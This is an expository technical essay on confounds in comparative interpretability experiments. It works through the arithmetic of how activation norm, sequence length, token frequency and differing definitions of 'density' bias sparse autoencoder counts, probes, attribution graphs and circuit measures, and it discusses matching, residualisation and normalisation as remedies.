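# Confounds from activation norm, density, sequence length and token frequency in comparative interpretability experiments

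## What these experiments compare, and what else differs between the inputs

Interpretability research tries to explain a language model's behaviour from the intermediate numbers it computes. In much of this work, a researcher runs one model on two kinds of text, such as easy and hard questions or English and Hindi, and takes the same internal measurement on both. The researcher then reports that one kind activates more features, is easier to decode, or has a different pattern of influence on the answer. But the two kinds of text nearly always differ in other ways. One may be longer, use rarer words, or produce larger vectors inside the model, and any of these differences can change the measurement even if the model handles both kinds in the same way.

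### Inside the model

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks and a few control symbols. How it divides the text affects any token count. For example, the tokeniser used in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) marks capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token, so the same letters can take more tokens in upper case than in lower case.

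A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in this literature, has 26 layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both compute an update and add it to the vector already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector at one token and one layer is an activation. Its geometric length is the activation norm, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5.

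Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the norm tends to grow with depth unless the updates point against what has already accumulated, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. The norm also varies between tokens at the same depth. Most of the model never receives this information, because a normalisation step rescales the vector before each attention step and each MLP. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes this essentially as new h = h + F(Norm(h)), where h is the residual stream and F is whatever the layer computes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), current models usually use RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate by the root-mean-square of all of them and then applies a learned weight to each. Doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first and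 also discards overall size.

Naihin and Stambler (2026) point out in *Size Doesn't Matter* that the attention step and the MLP work from the vector's direction, while measurements of the residual stream reflect both its direction and its size. The norm still matters to the model, because large activations are harder to redirect. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only about 6 degrees.

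### The instruments and what they yield

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that researchers train on activations collected from the model. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries. An encoder scores every direction by how strongly it is present, a cut-off sets most of the scores to zero, and a decoder adds up the remaining directions in proportion to their scores. Training reduces the difference between this sum and the original activation. A feature is one dictionary direction together with its value on each token. Researchers hope, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), that allowing only a few active features at a time encourages each to match one understandable concept. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can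 replace that step of the computation.

Comparisons usually use an SAE to measure the average size of feature values, the number of active features, or the distinct-feature count (the number of different features active at least once in an input). All of these depend on choices that a reader can easily miss. "Active" can mean above zero or above some threshold. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.1 for one model and 100 for another because their activations differ that much in scale. Each feature also has one value per token, so the researcher has to reduce these to one number per input. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) does this in two ways, taking a feature's maximum over a passage and, separately, the share of the passage's tokens on which the feature is active. A longer passage is more likely to have a high maximum because it contains more tokens.

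A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property from activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. Researchers measure its accuracy on examples held back from training, and "easier to probe" means higher accuracy. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) criticise work with probes for lacking consistent baselines and often failing to test causally whether the model uses the property at all. A probe will also learn to use anything that separates its classes. If every favourable review is short and the activations reflect length, the probe can score well without detecting sentiment.

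Attribution graphs go further and try to show how a model produced one output. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the nodes are the active transcoder features at each token, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge's weight is the source feature's value multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. To make contributions add up exactly, the method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. Experiments compare attribution mass, which is the total or share of estimated influence on an output that the graph assigns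 to a set of tokens, features or edges.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally as a small subset of the model's components and the connections between them that, on its own, does a particular task nearly as well as the whole model. The components are usually MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step), and a connection, or edge, means that one component takes in what another added to the residual stream. Automated searches remove edges one after another and keep those whose removal changes the output noticeably. Two circuits can differ in size, in which edges they contain, and in how well each does the other's task. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition depends on the method. A stricter cut-off for keeping edges can produce a smaller circuit for the same model and task.

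### Four meanings of "density"

The vocabulary for these quantities is a mess. "Density", and "sparsity" as its opposite, refer to at least four different things.

A feature's firing rate is the fraction of tokens, over some large body of text, on which it is active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing texts that activate chosen features, calls the same quantity "activation density" and, for one family of SAEs, counts anything above 0.5% as high. A firing rate of 1% is therefore high by the second threshold but well below the first.

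L0 is the number of features active on a token. Its mean over a text equals the sum of all the features' firing rates on that text. The SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) keeps exactly 32 of its 4,096 features active on each token, so the average feature fires on 32/4,096 of tokens, or about 0.8%. With an SAE of this type, L0 cannot differ between two sets of inputs, because the designer fixed it in advance. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which builds artificial activations out of known features, the designers instead choose the firing probabilities, which produce an L0 of 34. Many papers call this count "L0 sparsity", although a higher L0 means less sparsity. For example, *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, describes a baseline that leaves practically every component active as having very high L0 sparsity.

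Concentration is the share of an activation vector's squared norm that sits in its largest coordinates, so it can be computed without an SAE. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) divide the sum of squares of the top few per cent of coordinates, ranked by absolute size, by the sum of all the squares. The largest coordinate of (3, 1, 1, 1) holds 9/12 of the total, or 75%, while each coordinate of (2, 2, 2, 2) holds 25%. Multiplying either vector by ten leaves these percentages unchanged. Jin and colleagues call a high value sparsity, but it has no fixed relation to L0. SAE features are directions that generally involve many coordinates, so a vector made of two features can be spread evenly over all its coordinates, and a vector concentrated in a few coordinates can take many features to rebuild.

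Graph density is the number of edges in an attribution graph or circuit divided by the number possible. Ten nodes allow 90 directed edges between different nodes, so a ten-node graph with nine edges has a density of 10%.

Studies that use different measures from this group cannot be compared directly. If one study reports that hard questions give "sparser" final vectors and another reports that they give "denser" graphs, the findings neither contradict nor support each other.

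### The standard design

*Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) averages SAE feature values over phrases in languages with plentiful training text and in languages with less, and reports the gap at every layer as a percentage. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, and compares correct with incorrect steps by the number of active features, their influence and graph density. Jin and colleagues take the last layer's vector at the last token of a prompt and track how concentrated it is as the questions get harder.

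Experiments on different subjects share the same reasoning. Two sets of inputs differ in some property, a measurement differs between the sets, and the researcher concludes that the model processes the property differently. This conclusion follows only if nothing else that could affect the measurement differs between the sets. Otherwise, the result may have what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists as a mismatch between estimand and claim, in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about.

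Suppose a researcher writes 200 easy questions, such as "What colour is a ripe banana?", and 200 hard ones, such as "If a monopsonist faces a binding minimum wage set below the competitive level, what happens to employment, and why?" The easy questions average 10 tokens and the hard ones 40. The hard ones also contain rarer words, which add to the length because a tokeniser tends to split a word like "monopsonist" into several pieces. Those pieces may be fairly common even though the word is not, so token frequency, meaning how often a token occurs in the model's training text, is a different variable from word frequency.

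Now suppose that exactly 50 features are active on every token in both sets. An easy question then produces 500 feature activations and a hard one 2,000. The researcher could truthfully write that hard questions activate four times as many features, and a reader would probably infer that the model is thinking harder, even though the number of active features per token is the same. The number of distinct features would most likely rise too, but by a smaller factor, since features recur.

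Dividing by length deals with that problem but leaves others. Rare tokens may have larger or smaller norms than common ones, and a larger norm can push an SAE's scores over the cut-off. Tokens late in a long question have more preceding context. The first token often has a massive activation (an extremely large value in a few coordinates). It makes up a tenth of an easy question but a fortieth of a hard one, so it has more weight in the easy question's average.

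Length is arguably part of what makes a question hard. Jin and colleagues count context length as one of four axes of difficulty, along with reasoning complexity, the number of answer options, and conflict between the prompt and what the model has learned. Whether to remove the effect of length therefore depends on why the inputs differ in length.

### Confounders, mediators and null models

A confounder is a variable that affects both which condition an input falls in and the measurement. In the example, length is a confounder if the people who sorted the questions rated some as hard because they were long. If the researcher doesn't control for length, it creates a difference in the measurement that they will attribute to difficulty.

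A mediator is a variable through which the condition really acts on the measurement. Suppose hard questions lead the model to write longer answers, and the researcher counts features over the answers. Length is then one of the things difficulty does, and removing it removes part of the effect. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen (2018), in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference*, give the epidemiologist's rule: control for common causes, and leave mediators alone if the total effect is what you want. Their example is education and happiness, where many analyses adjust for income even though education probably works partly by raising it. A worked example in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education research, puts numbers on the loss. A total effect of 0.48 consists of a direct effect of 0.35 and an indirect one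 of 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, and an analysis that controls for the mediator returns only the 0.35. (Mueller and colleagues, like much of the interpretability literature, use "mediator" for a component of the model, such as a neuron or an attention head, that carries an input's effect to the output. The statistical idea is the same but the candidates are different.)

Activation norm is hard to classify as a confound. The model computes it after the researcher has assigned the prompt to a set, so the norm cannot have caused the assignment. It can still transmit the influence of something that did, for example when rare tokens have unusual norms and an SAE responds to those norms. It can also be part of the real effect. Sun and colleagues examine a proposed mechanism of this kind, in which a model adds to its activation along directions that the output step barely uses. This raises the norm, so the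 final normalisation shrinks everything else, which flattens the output probabilities and makes the model less confident about its next token. If hard questions triggered this mechanism, dividing out the norm would remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

A null model is a procedure that keeps chosen nuisance properties and destroys the property of interest, to show what the measurement gives by default. It matters because the default is often far from zero or chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several candidates, including networks with random weights, partly trained networks and shuffled labels, and warns that each suits a different question. Shuffling "easy" and "hard" at random over all 400 questions in the example would spread the long questions evenly across the two labels. A gap due entirely to length would then be far larger than any gap in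 the shuffled data, and would pass the test. Shuffling only among questions of equal length keeps the length difference in the null, so the same gap would fail the test.

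## How norm, length and frequency enter each measurement

For most of these measurements, simple arithmetic gives much of the default difference without running a null model. The calculations below keep the model's processing fixed and change only the vector norms, the number of tokens or the mix of words.

### Norm and the SAE's cut-off

An SAE's encoder holds one direction, w, for each feature, and scores the feature by taking the inner product of w with the activation x. That inner product is the product of three numbers:

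score = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(w, x)

Here ‖w‖ is the encoder norm, ‖x‖ is the activation norm, and the cosine measures alignment, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. (Most SAEs subtract a fixed vector from the activation first, so strictly ‖x‖ is the norm after that subtraction.)

A feature with encoder norm 1, a cosine of 0.1 with the token's activation and a cut-off of 6 scores 5 when the activation norm is 50 and stays off. If the norm rises to 70 at the same angle, the feature scores 7 and switches on. With this cut-off, a feature needs a cosine of 0.12 to switch on at norm 50 but only about 0.086 at norm 70, so every feature with a cosine between those values switches on too. The rise in L0 depends on how many features fall in that range, which differs between SAEs.

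The model's own output depends far less on norm than on direction. Naihin and Stambler took random pairs of tokens and swapped either the directions or the norms of their activations. Swapping directions changed the model's output probabilities 219 times as much as swapping norms did. They also report norms of about 58 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, about 407 at layer 27 of the same model, and 6.3 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. Raw feature values from different layers or models are therefore on different scales.

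Some SAEs are given activations with the norm already removed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) rescales every activation to norm 1 before encoding it. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) divides each activation by its root-mean-square, because SAEs trained on raw Gemma 2 2B activations became unstable in the deeper layers. When an SAE is given unnormalized activations, the norm's effect depends on the rule for choosing which scores to keep.

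**ReLU** adds a bias to each score, then sets negative results to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that a negative bias acts as a threshold, and that the feature's value is then proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. With a bias of −6, doubling the norm from 70 to 140 raises the example feature's value from 1 to 8. If the bias is zero, whether the feature is on depends only on the sign of the cosine, so norm cannot change L0.

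**JumpReLU**, as described in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), keeps the whole score if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The example feature outputs 0 at norm 50, 7 at norm 70 and 14 at norm 140. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, each feature has its own learned threshold, so features switch on at different points as the norm rises.

The number of active features (L0) in a JumpReLU SAE can drift for reasons unrelated to content. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 256 that ended up with 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings. Across all ten settings, reconstruction quality correlated at +0.96 with how consistently the SAE picked the same features. The correlation was −0.55 across the seven settings where L0 stayed between 240 and 320, so the positive correlation came entirely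 from the three settings where L0 had shifted.

**TopK** keeps the k highest scores on each token, so L0 cannot exceed k whatever the norm. Gao and colleagues' encoder has no bias after the inner product, and multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. In versions that add a bias, the order can change with the norm. Suppose feature A has cosine 0.10 and bias 3, while feature B has cosine 0.14 and no bias. At norm 50, A scores 8 and B scores 7. At norm 100, A scores 13 and B scores 14. L0 is the same on both tokens, but the set of active features can differ. Encoder norm also affects the ranking. Without biases, a feature with encoder norm 2 and cosine 0.10 outranks one with encoder norm 1 and cosine 0.15 at any activation norm.

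Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training also removes the cap on how many latents can be active per token. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) notes that the thresholded SAE matches the original's L0 on average, but not on each token.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced **BatchTopK**, which keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n tokens. With two tokens and k = 2, it keeps four scores. Suppose both tokens have cosines of 0.20, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 with the same four features, all with encoder norm 1. If both tokens have norm 50, each gets two active features. If one has norm 100 instead, its scores are 20, 15, 12 and 8, while the other's are 10, 7.5, 6 and 4, so the first gets three active features and the second gets one. The average is still two, but one token has three times as many active features as the other even though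 both point in exactly the same direction.

This competition happens mostly during training. Afterwards, Bussmann and colleagues replace it with a single threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest score kept in each batch over many batches. The SAE then behaves like a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all features. In one of their SAEs, the number of active features per token (L0) ranged from 1 to more than 80.

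The lowest counts of active features came from the marker that opens each text, even though first tokens often have massive activations, which would predict high counts if only norm mattered. But tokens also differ in direction, and a very large vector that lies almost entirely along one feature can have cosines near zero with all the others. The arithmetic describes the effect of stretching a given vector, so it doesn't imply that tokens with higher norms will always have more active features.

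### Length and the number of distinct features

Suppose a feature is active on each token independently with probability p. It is inactive on all T tokens of an input with probability (1 − p)^T, so it is active at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T. The expected number of distinct features active in the input is the sum of this last probability over all features.

With 1,000 features that each fire on 1% of tokens, L0 averages 10 per token at any input length, but the number of distinct features that fire grows from about 182 in a 20-token input to about 331 in a 40-token input. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't remove the effect of length, because the shorter input then scores higher, with 9.1 distinct features per token against 8.3. By 400 tokens, about 982 of the 1,000 features have appeared, so doubling the length adds almost none.

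Even at a fixed length, L0 doesn't determine the number of distinct features. Five always-on features plus 5,000 that each fire on 0.1% of tokens also give an L0 of 10, but they yield about 104 distinct features in 20 tokens instead of 182. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists a family of nearly always-on features, active on more than 90% of tokens. These add to L0 on nearly every token but contribute almost nothing to differences in the distinct count.

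The formula wrongly assumes that features fire independently at each token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that up to 80% of the variance of an activation lies within the span of the preceding 500 tokens' activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents an SAE whose features have their own timescales. If the 1,000 features came on in blocks of five tokens, with the same 1% firing rate, 20 tokens would give each feature only four independent chances to fire. The expected counts would fall to about 39 at 20 tokens and 77 at 40. The formula would therefore overstate the counts, and the ratio between the long and short inputs would be nearly 2 rather than 1.8.

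Firing rates also change along the sequence. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, at each position across many texts, and found that it rose steadily. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether features respond to newly generated text that should activate them. Most features responded even when the relevant token came early, but failures were more common after short prefixes. The tokens that a longer input adds therefore differ in kind from the earlier ones, and with an SAE that lets L0 vary, even the average L0 per token may depend on length.

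### Sums, means and maxima

The table shows the expected results of three ways of pooling a feature's values over tokens. It compares two hypothetical features at the average lengths of the easy and hard questions in the earlier example. The scattered feature has value 10 on a random 5% of tokens and value 1 on the rest. The opening feature has value 50 on the first token and 0 elsewhere.

| Pooling | Scattered, 10 tokens | Scattered, 40 tokens | Opening, 10 tokens | Opening, 40 tokens |
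|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14.5 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean | 1.45 | 1.45 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Maximum | 4.6 | 8.8 | 50 | 50 |

Summing multiplies the scattered feature's value by four, and taking the maximum nearly doubles it. Taking the mean gives the right value for the scattered feature but cuts the opening feature's value to a quarter. No pooling rule removes the effect of length from both. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes several real features like the opening one, whose maximum occurs only on the begin-of-text token. Max pooling gives such a feature the same value for every input.

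*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without a reminder not to infer unsupported connections, and summed each feature's absolute values over the prompt. In a task about two animal communities, the total for features about negative behaviour was 9.0%, 16.7% and 12.9% higher with the reminder in three models. The reminder also made the prompt longer, so the total would probably have risen somewhat regardless of the reminder's content.

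They repeated the analysis with mean pooling and reported consistent results. That agreement is weak evidence for one of their main statistics, the ratio of positive-behaviour to negative-behaviour activation. If prompts within a condition have equal length, the token count cancels and the ratio is the same whether activations are summed or averaged. A placeholder reminder of about the same length, with no warning in it, was a more informative check. It produced smaller or inconsistent changes, so length is unlikely to explain the whole shift, although the words of the real reminder may themselves activate features about analysis and uncertainty. In a task about suspicious coincidences, summed activation for details of the scenario went down. Length cannot explain that decrease, because extra tokens can only add to a sum of absolute values.

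### Common tokens and rare features

Some features respond to a single token. The 205 hand-picked features in *ContextBench* include detectors for ";", "?", "I" and "off". A perfect full-stop detector fires exactly as often as full stops occur. If one set of texts has a full stop every 10 tokens and another every 25, the detector's firing rate is 10% in the first and 4% in the second. We can't infer anything from these rates about how the model processes either set, except that it registers the full stops.

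Word-specific features also make the distinct-feature count depend on vocabulary, so two inputs of equal length can have different counts if one repeats more words. For example, forty different words can activate forty of these features, compared with one for a single word repeated forty times.

Measured rates are noisy for rare features. A feature with rate p should be active about Np times in N tokens, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of Np if the tokens are independent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens. A feature with a rate of 1 in 10,000 should be active about 32 times in that sample, give or take 6. At 1 in 100,000, it should be active about 3 times, give or take 2, so an apparent doubling is very weak evidence of a real difference. For one model, Apertus-8B, the researchers had to sample 2,000 candidate features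 to get about 250 active ones. When they drew new activating examples from the same texts, the lists of most interpretable features overlapped little more than expected by chance on three of their four scores.

Unequal sample sizes turn this noise into a bias. The 200 easy questions contain 2,000 tokens and the 200 hard ones contain 8,000. A feature that fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens in both sets has an 18% chance of firing at least once in the easy set and a 55% chance in the hard set. Out of 1,000 such features, about 451 would fire only in the hard set and about 81 only in the easy set. A list of "features unique to hard questions" would therefore be long even if difficulty had no effect on any of them.

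A feature can pass a filter for dead features and still be too rare to appear in a comparison. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. A feature that activates once per million tokens on average will almost always pass that test, but it has only about a 1% chance of activating in a 10,000-token comparison.

### How a probe can read length

If easy questions average 10 tokens and hard ones 40, length alone can separate most of them. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 10 tokens in each set, a cutoff at 25 tokens classifies about 93% of the questions correctly. A probe that recovers length from the activations could match that accuracy without detecting difficulty. Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a property, like length here, that stands in for the intended one.

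Activations seem to carry information about response length. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared responses shorter than 1,000 tokens with responses longer than 8,000. The SAE directions most active in each group formed two clusters, separated weakly in early layers and more clearly in middle and late ones. The long responses presumably also came from different problems than the short ones, so the clusters may partly reflect content. A probe trained to detect difficulty could use either length or content.

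Pooled activations can encode sequence length even when no single token's activation does. A sum over tokens grows with the number of tokens. A mean includes the first token's vector divided by the sequence length, so if some coordinate is 1,000 on the first token and near zero elsewhere, its mean is about 100 for a 10-token question and 25 for a 40-token one. A linear probe can use this difference to distinguish short questions from long ones.

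Mean pooling also reduces noise more in longer sequences. Suppose a coordinate varies independently across tokens with variance σ². Its mean over T tokens has variance σ²/T, so the standard deviation of the mean is half as large at 40 tokens as at 10. If sentiment shifts the coordinate's average by 0.6σ between favourable and unfavourable reviews, a probe on that coordinate gets about 83% right on 10-token reviews and 97% on 40-token reviews, even though the signal per token is the same.

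Correlation between tokens shrinks this advantage. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the mean becomes σ²(1 + 0.2(T − 1))/T, and the accuracies fall to 71% and 74%. Lubana and colleagues found that activations depend strongly on context, so the gain from length could lie anywhere between these cases, and a study that compares probes across lengths would have to measure it.

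Norm affects a linear probe just as it affects an SAE score, because the probe also takes an inner product and compares it with a cut-off. A probe fitted on activations of norm 50 can classify an activation differently when its norm rises to 70, even if its direction stays the same.

### Attribution: activation times gradient

Many attribution methods estimate a coordinate's contribution to an output by multiplying the coordinate's value by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the coordinate changes slightly. Whether activation norm affects this estimate depends on the operations between the coordinate and the output.

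If the output reads the vector only through RMSNorm, a pure rescaling cancels. Multiplying x by c leaves the output unchanged, so any given small step in x now has 1/c of its former effect. The gradient shrinks by c, the activation grows by c, and the product stays put. (The cancellation is exact only up to a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, 10⁻⁵ in the experiments of *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026).)

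The vector (3, 4) has norm 5, so dividing its first coordinate by the norm gives an output of 0.6. (RMSNorm differs from this only by a constant factor.) The gradients of the output are 0.128 for the first coordinate and −0.096 for the second. Multiplying each coordinate by its gradient gives contributions of 3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × −0.096 = −0.384. Doubling the vector to (6, 8) halves the gradients and leaves the contributions unchanged.

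Raw gradients through LayerNorm depend on the input's norm, so comparing their sizes requires multiplying the norm back in (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023, *Observable Propagation*). Otherwise, a token with twice the norm appears half as influential. LayerNorm affects the gradient's direction much less, and in the paper's tests the cosine similarity between gradients computed with and without it never fell below 0.998.

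The contributions in the example add up to zero, although the output is 0.6. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that this happens at every LayerNorm, apart from the effect of the same tiny constant. The exact gradient, which *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) derives, has no component along the normalised activation, because moving in that direction only changes the norm. Attributions summed over the whole vector are therefore close to zero whatever the model does. Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the divisor as a constant. In the example, the gradients become 1/5 and 0, the contributions become 0.6 and 0, and their total matches the output. Freezing the divisors, as Ameisen and colleagues do, has the same effect. Doubling the activation still leaves the total unchanged, since 6 × 1/10 is also 0.6.

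Biases and thresholds prevent the norm from cancelling. Consider the ReLU feature with bias −6, whose value is 1 at norm 70 and 8 at norm 140. If a later normalisation divides by the norm, the feature's contribution is proportional to 1/70 at norm 70 and 8/140 at norm 140, which is four times as large. The JumpReLU version gives equal contributions at these norms, 7/70 and 14/140, but its value is 0 at norm 50. A transcoder avoids this problem if it reads the MLP's input after normalisation.

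Attributions can also change with norm because later layers add to the residual stream. Suppose an early layer leaves a vector of length 10, and a later MLP, whose output depends only on that vector's direction, adds an update of length 10 at right angles. After the final normalisation to length 1, each part has size 0.71. If the early vector doubles in length, the MLP still adds 10, but the final sizes become 0.89 for the early vector and 0.45 for the update. The attribution to the MLP falls by more than a third, although its computation is the same. This reflects a real change in the model's final vector, unlike a change confined to an SAE's readings.

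Sequence length also affects attribution scores. If contributions must add up to an output of 6, they average 0.6 over 10 tokens and 0.15 over 40. If influence were spread evenly, a 10-token question would receive 10% of the attribution mass in a 100-token prompt but 2.5% in a 400-token one. A longer document therefore reduces the question's share by default.

### Graph density and graph size

The software package *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs. Before pruning, each graph has a node for every active feature and every input token, so the number of nodes grows with prompt length and L0.

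A directed graph with n nodes has n(n − 1) possible edges, so if the number of edges per node stays fixed, density falls as the graph grows. At ten edges per node, a graph of 101 nodes has 1,010 of 10,100 possible edges, a density of 0.10, while a graph of 201 nodes has 2,010 of 40,200, a density of 0.05. The average degree, which counts edges into and out of a node, is 20 in both graphs.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) use both measures to compare correct and incorrect answers to questions that come with retrieved documents. They merge features by token, so a longer answer adds nodes. Each group contains 500 graphs per dataset, but the graphs can still differ in size.

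Several of their other measures also depend on graph size. If the edges in the two graphs above were placed at random, without loops, the fraction of three-node groups with no edges among them would rise from 51% to 73%. The highest PageRank score, which measures how far one node dominates the flow, tends to fall as nodes are added because the scores sum to one. The longest path tends to lengthen with more nodes.

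Guo and colleagues found that the graphs for correct answers had longer paths and a lower maximum PageRank, as larger graphs would. But these graphs also had higher density, a higher average degree and fewer disconnected groups, which larger graphs with the same number of edges per node would not have. A difference in size alone could explain either set of results, but not both together.

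## What matching, residualising and normalising remove

When two sets of questions differ in length, a researcher can try to remove the influence of length from the result in three common ways. Matching keeps only questions of similar length, residualisation predicts the measurement from length and analyses what is left over, and normalisation divides the measurement by length. All three can also be applied to activation norm and token frequency. Any of them can leave some of the nuisance variable's influence in the result, or remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

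### Matching

In the simplest version of matching, the researcher sorts the questions into bins by length, compares easy with hard questions within each bin, and averages the differences. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, cites a 1968 result that five bins remove at least 90% of the bias from a single variable. The remainder can still matter if the bias is large. In the earlier example, length alone gives each hard question 1,500 extra feature activations, so five bins could still leave 150 of them.

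Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each hard question with the easy question closest to it in length. A caliper is the largest length gap allowed within a pair, and hard questions with no partner inside it are dropped. Tighter calipers give more similar pairs but fewer of them. Stuart advises making these choices without looking at the outcome, so that researchers can't adjust the caliper until they get the result they prefer.

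Exact matching on several variables leaves few pairs. In a 1947 study that Stuart describes, matching on six categories produced 23 exact pairs from pools of 671 and 523 people. The usual solution is to match on a single number, the propensity score, which is each item's estimated probability of belonging to one group given all the nuisance variables.

Researchers check the match with the standardised mean difference, the gap between the group means divided by the standard deviation. A significance test is the wrong check, as *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) argues. Suppose 27 matched pairs still differ by 3 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The standardised difference is 0.3, but the t-statistic is only about 1.1, far from significant, because the sample is small. With 50 active features per token, those 3 tokens add an average of 150 feature activations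 per hard question. The paper recommends matching to a reasonable degree and including the nuisance variable in the final analysis.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, matched features instead of inputs. They call a feature dominant if it contributes a large share of total feature activation on an average token, and compared the most dominant quarter of each SAE's features with the rest. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a judge model used that explanation to rank three pieces of text by how strongly they activate the feature. The score is the share of trials in which the judge ranked all three correctly, and guessing would score one in six. Dominant features scored lower, but they also fire more often, which could have explained the difference.

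Within each SAE, Zhang and Wang ranked the features by firing rate and paired each dominant feature with the nearest feature from the other three quarters that was not already paired. A caliper of 0.05 allows a gap of up to five percentile points.

| Caliper | Pairs retained | Standardised difference in firing rate | Accuracy gap, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | – | 0.715 | −1.59 (−2.30 to −0.89) |
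| 0.20 | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 (−2.85 to −1.16) |
| 0.10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 (−3.07 to −1.07) |
| 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 (−3.67 to −1.24) |

If firing rate explained the gap, the gap should have shrunk as the imbalance in firing rate fell. Instead, it widened at every caliper, so the control strengthens the finding, though I am more cautious about the widening itself.

The intervals overlap. The strictest caliper also discards 45% of the dominant features, so part of the change may come from which features remain. Zhang and Wang didn't match on feature type either, so the dominant features and their partners could still differ in, for example, how many respond to grammar.

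### Residualisation

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, add a little random noise to a prompt's input vectors and measure how far the model's hidden states move, relative to their norm. They call this susceptibility, and found that it depends strongly on prompt length. Their correction fits a line on logarithmic scales:

log(susceptibility) = a + b × log(length) + residual

The residual replaces the raw value. A tiny constant inside the first logarithm keeps it defined when susceptibility is zero. Suppose the slope b is −1, so expected susceptibility halves when length doubles. If a typical 100-token prompt scores 8, a typical 400-token prompt should score 2. A 400-token prompt that scores 3 therefore has a positive residual, even though its raw score is lower than the typical 100-token prompt's.

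They fit a and b separately for each type of task, on calibration questions kept apart from the test. They then used high-scoring prompts to build a vector meant to improve reasoning when added to the hidden states. Accuracy on 500 maths problems was 82.4% with no added vector, 83.8% when the prompts were chosen by raw susceptibility, and 84.8% when they were chosen by the corrected score. The correction therefore gained five problems, which is weak evidence that it isolates anything about reasoning.

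Subtracting a fitted curve removes the effect of length only if the curve has the right shape. In the earlier example of 1,000 features that each fire on 1% of tokens, the expected distinct-feature count is 182 at 20 tokens, 634 at 100 and 982 at 400. A straight line through the shortest and longest texts predicts about 350 at 100 tokens, so a set of 100-token texts would appear to activate 284 extra features. A log-log line like the one in *SPARK* predicts about 450, still far too low.

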